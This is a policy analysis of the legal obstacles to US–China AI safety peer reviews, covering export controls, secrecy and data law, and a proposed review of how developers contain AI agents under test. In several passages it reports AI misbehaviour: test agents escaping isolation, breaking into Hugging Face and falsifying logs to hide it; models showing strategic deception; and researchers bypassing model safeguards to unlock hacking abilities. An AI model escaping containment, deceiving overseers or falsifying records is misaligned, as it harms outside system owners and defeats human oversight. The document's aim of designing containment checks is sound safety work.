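In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the control list, with a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training. That May, before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Mayer Brown's account from June 2026 describes a policy of not enforcing the rule, which protects companies less than a repeal would, because officials could start enforcing it. Reviewers would not need the weights, so an American developer that gave them to a Chinese company would take a large legal risk with no benefit to the review.

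### Companies on the Entity List

An American developer has much less freedom if its Chinese counterpart is on the Entity List. For most listed companies, Commerce requires a licence for everything the EAR cover, including the ordinary unpublished knowledge that other Chinese companies can receive without one. Officials often start by presuming they will refuse the application.

Several Chinese AI organisations are on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Commerce added Huawei in May 2019, and SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Yitu that October. It added Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence two months later. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation, were not among those additions. Commerce can add a company at short notice, so an American developer would need to check the list before every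 meeting.

The break-in at Hugging Face, where a Z.ai model reportedly helped the defenders, shows how little cooperation the law can allow. An American may download a published model, since that sends nothing to its maker. But an American who told Z.ai's engineers unpublished details of how the attacking agents worked might have needed a licence.

Commerce has made an exception for technical standards. After it listed Huawei, American companies stayed away from some standards meetings because they feared that talking to Huawei's engineers would count as an illegal export. Commerce relaxed the rules in 2022 and again in 2024. Americans may now share less sensitive technology with listed companies while developing a standard, as long as they intend to publish the result. Developers from both countries could use this exception to write common safety criteria, like the document WANO's reviewers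 work from. The exception would not cover discussions of how well a particular company met the criteria, because those findings would be confidential.

The list's restrictions could soon cover many more companies. In September 2025 Commerce issued a rule extending them to any business at least 50% owned by listed organisations, but it suspended the rule that November as part of a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. The extended truce ends at the same time, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026).

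Until then, an unlisted subsidiary of Huawei, for example, counts as a separate company, though an American would still have to make sure it was not passing information to its parent. If the rule takes effect, a developer will have to check who owns a Chinese visitor's employer as well as the employer's name. Ownership can be difficult to establish for young companies with many investors. A visit planned for the spring of 2027 might not need a licence when the two sides agree to it but need one by the time it takes place.

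### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

For 18 days in June 2026, the American government treated the use of an AI model as an export. At 5:21 on a Friday evening, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to people "whether inside or outside the United States", according to a company statement quoted by Biswas in *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort its customers by nationality quickly enough, so it switched off both models for everyone.

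An American official confirmed to the press that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Researchers had reportedly bypassed the safeguards and gained access to the models' full hacking ability, which includes finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

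On 26 June Commerce exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5. Commerce ended the whole order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of government measures.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. It does not publish these letters, including this one.

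Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another rule lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds are open to challenge. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also told companies in published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, and Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that legislators think Commerce lacks that power now. The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries,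 but the letter also covered Canadians and Germans.

Loveless (2026) makes the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of civilian product with military uses that they exist to govern. This is persuasive about models in general, but it does not by itself show that answering a user's question exports the model. Commerce might reply that the answer itself can be harmful enough to control, for instance if it contains working code for an attack. Mayer Brown mentions a similar, narrower reading, in which officials were concerned about what the models could produce and did not claim control over all models.

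No court has publicly settled the question. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers. Commerce has withdrawn the order, so the judge may have nothing left to decide.

The objection about Canadians and Germans would not help a Chinese reviewer, because the military intelligence rule names China. A session in which the reviewer asked an unreleased model to break into a system would be especially risky legally. The host would also have to check its ordinary office tools, since the National Law Review warns that foreign staff can reach a controlled model through an internal program that passes their requests to it. Even if the host's lawyers were satisfied, a letter could arrive the evening before the visit.

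### Personal data in the logs

Incident records often contain conversations with customers, and a Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 limits Chinese access to Americans' sensitive personal data in bulk. The rule covers, for example, health or financial data on more than 10,000 people, or combinations of names and other identifiers for more than 100,000. A company cannot avoid the rule by removing the names or encrypting the records.

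The rule prohibits some commercial transactions, such as selling the data, and sets security conditions for others, including contracts with suppliers and employees. It is unclear whether an unpaid review would count as any of these. A developer could avoid the problem by showing reviewers only tests it had run itself, or by replacing real customers' conversations with invented ones. Reviewers would learn less from invented conversations, because they could not tell how the developer had handled a real complaint.

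The rule also exempts official business of the US government. A review that a federal agency commissioned would therefore be legally safer than one that two companies arranged themselves.

### What Chinese law restricts

China also controls technology exports, and its controls can apply to cooperation as well as sales. The Ministry of Commerce maintains a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. According to Pillsbury's *China Places Generation III & IV Nuclear Reactor Technology on Updated Catalogue* (2020), the August 2020 edition added 23 restricted technologies, two of which concerned modern nuclear reactors. The edition also restricted some AI, including technology for recommending content to individual users and understanding spoken commands.

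A Chinese company must apply to its provincial commerce department before it holds any substantive negotiations with foreigners about exporting a restricted technology. If the technology involves state secrets, it must first pass a confidentiality review. Once the company has approval to negotiate and has signed a contract, it must apply for an export licence, and the contract does not take effect until the licence is issued.

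American law has no general equivalent of this approval to negotiate. If a testing method fell within the catalogue, a Chinese developer might need official approval before discussing a review's scope with an American company. Most safety procedures probably fall outside the catalogue, but its entries are broad, and a company that guessed wrong would have to answer to its own government.

Pillsbury noted that a listing did not mean China would block an export, and the ministry said it wanted to regulate technology exports while expanding exchanges. Beijing may only want to know what its companies are sharing. That would be less restrictive than a ban, but officials could still delay a visit indefinitely.

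China's Data Security Law of 2021 also requires companies to get a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad. Rules issued in March 2024 eased this requirement, because a company need not treat its data as important unless the authorities have told it to or have published a description that covers it. Separate limits on personal data become stricter as the data covers more people, so a Chinese developer with hundreds of millions of users could exceed them by sending one large file.

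Secrecy law is harder to plan around because key Chinese terms have no clear limit. In 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data related to national security and interests. Its 2024 revision of the State Secrets Law extended protection to "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if they leaked. If an American asked how a laboratory protects its models, an ordinary question in a WANO-style review, a Chinese security official could see it as an attempt to collect such data. Both the American and the host would then be in personal danger.

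The state also influences who can travel. Staff with access to state secrets need approval to leave the country. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling prominent AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and, on their return, describe what they had done and whom they had met. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would disclose confidential information, or that American authorities would detain one of them as leverage. Soon afterwards The Information, a technology publication, reported that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand in their passports.

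These were private instructions reported in the press, not published laws, and they may have changed since. They still help explain Xiao's suggestion that the two sides meet online or in third countries. A Chinese reviewer who had to give such an account to officials could not keep WANO's promise of confidentiality. American counterintelligence staff put similar questions to the weapons scientists who visited China in the 1990s.

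China can also restrict American companies by name. In April 2025 it put 16 American organisations on an export control list and banned sales to them of items with both civilian and military uses. It later suspended the measure, and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that the suspension will continue for two months from 10 November. The suspension will therefore end at about the same time as the American suspension of the 50% rule, and a trade dispute in January could lead both countries to tighten their restrictions at once.

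### Company policy

Developers chose some of these barriers themselves. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its models to Chinese-controlled companies, wherever they are based, accepting a loss of hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the company cited "legal, regulatory, and security risks". OpenAI had earlier restricted access for developers in China. No published law required Anthropic to go so far, and it could make an exception for a visiting reviewer without asking Congress.

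A company's decision may also follow a request from officials. On 26 June 2026, the day Commerce partly relaxed its order to Anthropic, another American developer said it was releasing its new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Mayer Brown reports that the company expected the arrangement to be short. A developer that had just seen Anthropic lose the use of its best models would think carefully before refusing such a request. Officials who opposed visits from Chinese developers could probably stop them with a request instead of an order.

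### What a review could lawfully include

The table applies the rules to acts that might occur during a review. "Free" means a developer would not normally need permission, and "barred" means no ordinary licence would make the act lawful. The first two columns of answers concern an American developer under American law, and the last concerns a Chinese developer that does the same thing for an American visitor. The answers are general readings of the rules in late 2026, and a small change in the facts could alter any of them.

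Legal position of eight acts during a peer review

| Act | American host, Chinese company not on the Entity List | American host, company on the Entity List | Chinese host, American visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussing a published paper | Free | Free | Free |
| Drafting a safety standard for publication | Usually free | Usually free, under the standards exception | Unclear if the draft uses restricted technology |
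| Explaining an unpublished testing method | Usually free; licence needed for some hacking technology | Licence needed | Licence needed if the catalogue covers it; otherwise unclear |
| Showing incident logs without personal data | Usually free | Licence needed if they reveal unpublished technology | Unclear, because of data and secrecy law |
| Showing logs with many users' personal data | Unclear; barred if it counts as a sale of data | Unclear; licence also needed for any unpublished technology | Government assessment needed for large amounts |
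| Admitting a reviewer to an office | Free if no controlled technology is visible | Licence needed if any unpublished technology is visible | Unclear; barred where staff handle state secrets |
| Letting a reviewer test an unreleased model | Unclear since June 2026 | Unclear; licence needed if the test reveals unpublished technology | Unclear |
| Describing classified results of weapons tests | Barred | Barred | Barred if the results are state secrets |

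The last row could apply in practice. An American engineer who had seen the Top Secret results of tests of Anthropic's models on nuclear weapons topics could not legally discuss them with a Chinese colleague, however useful they were for safety.

The answers also depend on who visits whom. An American who watches Chinese engineers at work in Beijing and says little transfers hardly anything under American law, though the hosts take a risk under Chinese law. When the Chinese engineers return the visit, the Americans take the legal risk. But to be useful, an American reviewer in Beijing would have to explain at the exit meeting what the hosts should do better, and if the hosts worked for a listed company, that advice would probably need a licence.

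## What contact exists between the developers, and how a first review could run

Staff from American and Chinese AI companies meet, usually when a university, a think tank or a government invites both. As of September 2026, the two countries' leading companies had held no formal talks with each other about risk, according to Al Bayan's *لماذا تختلف أمريكا والصين حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, an Arabic version of a Financial Times report. Some of their employees had joined informal talks that think tanks organised.

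### Meetings since 2023

Two early meetings took place in Geneva in July and October 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere sent scientists and policy staff, who met people from Tsinghua University and other state-backed Chinese institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly on Middle East conflicts, convened both meetings, and American, British and Chinese officials knew about them. Participants discussed possible technical cooperation, and some of their proposals contributed to the talks around Britain's AI summit that November.

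ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, according to TodayHeadline's *US companies and Chinese experts engaged in secret diplomacy on AI safety*, a repost of the Financial Times report that revealed the meetings in January 2024. Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend. The Americans therefore met Chinese academics and policy experts but, as far as is known, no engineers from competing companies.

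The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which also began in 2023, bring together senior scientists such as Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Their statements carry scientific weight, but the signatories cannot make a company change how it tests its models.

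At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk at which they would stop developing or releasing a model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta signed, as did Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the original 16. Eight months later the US Commerce Department nevertheless put Zhipu, now better known as Z.ai, on the Entity List.

A meeting in Singapore in April 2025 produced the first Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended, along with academics from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The 2026 edition also had contributors from Chinese companies, and it is the clearest public example of people from rival American and Chinese developers working on the same safety document. The contributors agreed on what to study but did not examine how any company works.

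Unofficial talks continued in 2026 while the governments were slow to begin theirs. Concordia AI, a research organisation in Beijing, counted 12 Track II (unofficial) dialogues on AI safety between China and the West, according to Kimmel. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University, took part in several such dialogues in Shanghai and Beijing that summer. She found that people spoke more candidly because they did not have to reach a public consensus, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), an NPR report.

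Ideas from such talks can occasionally become policy. Sarah Beran, who handled China policy at the White House when China cut off military contacts in 2022, told NPR that American officials used Track II meetings to test ideas for restoring them, then negotiated through official channels. Participants in the 2026 AI talks have suggested shared methods for evaluating models, a way to disclose malicious use and an early-warning channel. One participant took a proposal to the Trump administration, but Al Bayan reported before the September summit that it had gained no momentum. The governments agreed on an incident channel at that summit, though it is unclear whether the proposal contributed.

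American developers also share safety knowledge in groups that Chinese developers don't belong to. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. All six are American. They share safety methods there, including how to build filters that stop a model from helping with nuclear weapons, which Anthropic developed with the US Energy Department, according to Asia Society. The United States likewise hosted a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco in late 2024 without inviting China, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*.

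### What the companies say about contact

The heads of the American companies want governments to cooperate, but they have said much less about meeting Chinese competitors. On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council that countries should begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and then build a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents (Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Both proposals would need technical information from developers, but neither would require developers to examine each other.

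Eleven days earlier, Amodei had published an essay calling on American laboratories to slow down while the United States kept its lead over China through chip controls and action against distillation. Xiao, whose Tsinghua department had taken part in the unofficial talks, told the Financial Times that the essay had disappointed Chinese safety experts because they wanted to work with Americans and it suggested there was less room to do so than they had thought.

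Chinese companies appear to have a mixed attitude to safety. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai have both spoken publicly about safety evaluation and responsible release. But executives and investors told the Financial Times that leading Chinese developers hardly discuss catastrophic risk internally. One executive said these developers generally assume that an American company will be first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) and will have to answer the ethical questions. A developer that thinks this way may see little reason to host a review.

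Published testing has become more common, though. Concordia AI found that five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results with at least one release over the previous year, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). Anthropic had counted three of 13 as of 2025. The two counts cover different companies and may use different standards, so they do not measure the change precisely.

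American and Chinese technology companies trade with each other despite suspicion on both sides. Alibaba stopped its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese government database reported a backdoor in it, according to Xiao. In late October 2026 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. A few days later Microsoft, Intel and Qualcomm exhibited beside Chinese companies at a technology fair in Wuzhen, and Microsoft had already made a DeepSeek model available to its customers, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). Companies from the two countries can evidently do business when both sides profit, but a safety review would bring no sales, so they would need another motive to take part.

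Even American rivals have only begun to examine each other. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's public models. Early in 2026 their lawyers discussed a binding agreement for more such tests. It would cover models already on sale but not unreleased ones, and neither company could keep the other's data, according to Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, which cites The Information. Rai's *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (2026) reports that the deal was still unfinished that September. An American and a Chinese company would find such a deal harder to reach than these two, which are based in the same city and were negotiating roughly the access that a paying customer has.

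### The likely Chinese counterparts

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the body most likely to arrange a review on the Chinese side. It began in February 2025 as China's self-described counterpart to the safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Unlike them, it is a network of existing institutions, and it mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that CnAISDA did not appear at the time to have the structure to test models independently.

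CnAISDA's strength is its connections. Its leading members include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Singer and colleagues found its leaders' claim of government support credible but could not establish its exact relationship with the government. CnAISDA could therefore probably find out whether Beijing would tolerate a review, but it could not promise on its own that officials would approve one.

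Shanghai AI Lab has more of the technical skill. In July 2025 it tested 18 models for seven risks, including hacking, self-replication and collusion between AI agents, which all bear on whether an agent will stay inside a test. Knight and Singer report that several models showed warning signs of strategic deception. The lab's researchers could question an American engineer on equal terms. But testing finished models does not show them how a company guards an unreleased one, so the lab could more easily supply reviewers than stand in for a commercial host.

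### An illustration: agents that escape from tests

A good subject for a first review would be how developers keep AI agents from reaching outside systems during tests. According to the Financial Times, American discussion concentrates on loss of control, while Chinese regulators worry more about present dangers such as cyber intrusions. An agent that escapes a test and breaks into someone else's computers is an example of both. Engineers can also discuss the principles of containment at low risk, as long as they leave out the details of a working system.

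The best-known case began on 11 July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for their cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. VOA reported that the agents also tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that his team first turned to closed American models for its defence, but their safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

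The timetable below is an illustration. It borrows the order of a WANO review, but the numbers are guesses.

Illustration: a first review of how two developers contain agents under test

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Both governments sign one page | 8 weeks |
| Hosts and team | The organisers choose two developers and eight reviewers | 6 weeks |
| Criteria | The team writes ten objectives in English and Chinese | 8 weeks |
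| Legal clearance | Both governments clear the topics, records and reviewers | 26 weeks |
| Review | The team and hosts meet in Singapore for ten working days | 2 weeks |
| Reports | Each host receives its findings, and the governments receive a joint statement | 4 weeks |
| Follow-up | Three reviewers check the corrections for three days | Six months later |

The stages before the follow-up take 54 weeks, and legal clearance accounts for nearly half of that time. Both developers would probably release new models during those weeks, so the review would have to examine working habits that continue from one model to the next.

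### Mandate, hosts and team

The developers could begin with their governments knowing only informally, as the Geneva participants did in 2023. That would be quicker, and no minister would have to defend it. But a Chinese engineer who answered questions about security would have no proof of permission, and an American company might have to explain the meeting to Congress. A signed page naming the subject and the forbidden questions would protect both.

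Bessent expects the governments to exchange practices for testing models, which gives officials a basis for such a page, though they would have to put it in writing. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes even the principle of human control over military decisions, which he announced after the Shenzhen meeting. If one government will give only oral approval, or asks for chips in return, the organisers should stop.

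CAISI is the obvious American agency to supervise the review, since it already evaluates American models and belongs to the department that issues export licences. But its position is weak. Officials reportedly told it in June 2026 to pause publishing its evaluations. Whoever supervises the review would also be wise to brief Congress before anyone travels. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he would be "very wary" of an AI channel with China because it would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

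The same team should review each host, and each host should have something to learn. OpenAI could tell reviewers the most about an escape, but it also faces the most embarrassment and legal exposure. A developer that has reported no escapes would be a more comfortable host, though it may have either better controls or an escape it failed to notice.

Every Chinese candidate has a drawback:

- Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, but the Entity List would make nearly every unpublished document a licensing problem.
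- DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are among six companies that three American agencies accused on 8 September 2026 of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.
- Shanghai AI Lab is not a typical commercial developer, so its practice would reveal little about the companies.

A Chinese company that is neither on the Entity List nor among the six would be the easiest host to defend in Washington. But officials might choose a company because it has little to disclose. Before accepting a host, the organisers could ask how many agent tests it ran in the past year and how many it stopped early. A host that ran very few would learn from the visit, but the visitors would learn little from it.

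The team of eight would have three Americans, three Chinese and two people from other countries, one of whom would lead. Two interpreters would join them. WANO sent 12 reviewers to Novovoronezh to cover 12 subjects, so eight should be enough for one subject. Britain's AI Security Institute could supply an experienced leader, and Knight and Singer suggest that the institute could help sustain talks with both powers. Beijing might prefer a Singaporean, even one with less experience, to a citizen of a close American ally.

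Engineers currently working for other developers would be peers in WANO's sense, but they would all work for the host's competitors. American developers already worry that outside evaluators could take secrets to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they have discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Staff of independent testing groups would pose less risk to the host's secrets but would know less about running a laboratory under commercial pressure. One compromise is to use company engineers who secure tests and do not train models, and to let each host reject two of the proposed reviewers.

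Replacing an engineer with an unknown official at the last minute would suggest that a government wants intelligence, as would questions about chips, unreleased models or colleagues' travel. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials have argued that AI talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may help persuade Congress, but it also gives Chinese hosts a good reason to say less.

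### Criteria and clearance

The organisers could adopt one developer's existing rules as the criteria, which would save two months but make one side's practice the standard for both. A new text takes longer, but both sides would own it. Following WANO, each objective would describe a result and leave the method to the host. Four of the ten might be:

- An agent under test can reach only the systems that its test requires.
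- Somebody outside the testing team can stop a test at any hour.
- The developer discovers an escape itself, without waiting for the victim to announce it.
- The developer promptly warns the owner of any system that an agent has reached.

The Hugging Face case shows why discovery needs its own objective, since the victim went public four days before OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source. Kimmel warns that terms such as "secure and controllable" can mean protecting users or protecting a country's own technology industry. Criteria that describe actions are less open to this confusion. If both hosts can meet all ten objectives on paper before the review begins, the objectives are too easy and the team should write harder ones.

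Publishing the criteria would let American participants use the legal exception for standards work, but the review itself would need separate clearance. A single approval for the whole visit would let reviewers follow up on unexpected answers, but cautious officials would be more likely to refuse it. Approving each sentence in advance would be safe, but participants could then only recite prepared answers. The governments could instead approve a list of topics for conversation and check each document.

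The half-year estimate for this is a guess, since neither country has a procedure for AI reviews like the US Energy Department's 45-day route for reactor safety. A Chinese host might even need permission to negotiate. The delay could also lead to one-sided disclosure, because the organisers may be tempted to start once the first host's records are ready. To prevent this, both hosts could give their records to the team leader, who would release both sets to the reviewers on the same day or release neither. The leader would need clearance as well.

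### Ten days in Singapore

The reviewers would learn most in the hosts' offices, but they would also learn much that has nothing to do with containment. Remote interviews would be cheaper but would leave little room for informal conversation. A neutral site would keep reviewers out of the hosts' offices and still let people talk over lunch. Singapore has already hosted meetings that included staff of American and Chinese developers.

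Its main weakness is that the reviewers would not see people at work. An exercise could partly make up for this, much as WANO's teams watch control-room crews on a simulator. Each host would bring six people, including engineers who run tests and someone who responds to alarms at night. The reviewers would use a published model and dummy computers to show them an agent that seemed to be breaking out of its test environment. They would watch who noticed, who had the authority to stop it and who was told. The two reviewers from third countries could also spend a day in each host's office beforehand, since neither would work for a rival.

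The first day would be for introductions and the last for findings. The eight days in between would alternate between the two hosts, so that neither would disclose everything before the other started. Each host would give 12 interviews and supply an index of 20 past incidents and near misses. The reviewers would choose six of these and read the records with names, customer data and technical details removed. They would have no access to models or internal systems.

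Redaction will cause arguments because, according to Reuters, what a laboratory regards as vital intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. The host could decide alone what to remove, which would reassure its lawyers but let it hide its worst failures. The leader could check the full records, but a host might reasonably refuse to show them to anyone. Both might accept a weaker check, such as a list giving the reason for each deletion. OpenAI says it already lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

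A host could rehearse its staff for weeks, so the reviewers would choose the exercise and the order of interviews on the day. They should be suspicious if only managers speak, if several people use the same phrases, or if none of the six records describes a mistake. The Soviet inspectors at Zaporizhzhia told their American visitors about unsolved problems, and a host that cannot name a single unsolved problem in four days has probably rehearsed its answers.

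Halfway through, the leader would also compare what the two hosts had disclosed. If one had explained the causes of three escapes and the other had described only its policies, the leader would suspend the review until the second produced something comparable. Each host should answer the questions that the other has answered, but requiring them to disclose equal amounts would be a mistake, because the host with more experience will have more failures to report.

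### The report and the statement

Each host would receive its own report in English and Chinese, with perhaps five areas for improvement. The host would have ten working days to correct factual errors but could not remove a finding. American developers have given less freedom than this to outside evaluators whose reports may become public. Anthropic, for example, says it reserves the right to approve reports by firms it has not worked with before. Hosts have less to fear from a confidential report, so reviewers can reasonably ask for more freedom.

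Sending each report to the other host would spread the lessons, but it would also reveal weaknesses to a competitor. Leaving out the names would protect nobody, since there are only two hosts. The two hosts could agree on a separate page of lessons that both were willing to share. The leader's institution could keep one copy of each report, which would be needed for the follow-up. The arrangement would probably end if findings appeared in a newspaper, an announcement of sanctions or a rival's product.

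Both governments would receive the same statement of about 150 words on the same day. It would give the review's dates, subject and team size, and say whether both hosts had answered the agreed questions. It would also say whether the reviewers had found a serious danger that a host refused to correct. A fuller statement would reassure officials more but make the next host less candid. Either government could publish the statement, but only in full, because an official could make a rival look reckless by quoting only part of it.

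Both governments would be tempted to question their own engineers when they returned home. The mandate could limit that questioning to what the statement covers, but nobody could enforce the limit. Hosts would have to watch for later signs of intelligence collection, such as attempts to break into systems whose protection they had described in general terms.

WANO returns after about two years, which is too long for AI. Six months after the reports, the leader and one reviewer from each country would meet both hosts again for three days. They would ask for evidence of each correction, such as a record showing that somebody had answered an alarm in time. If neither host had changed anything, the organisers would have little reason to arrange a second review.
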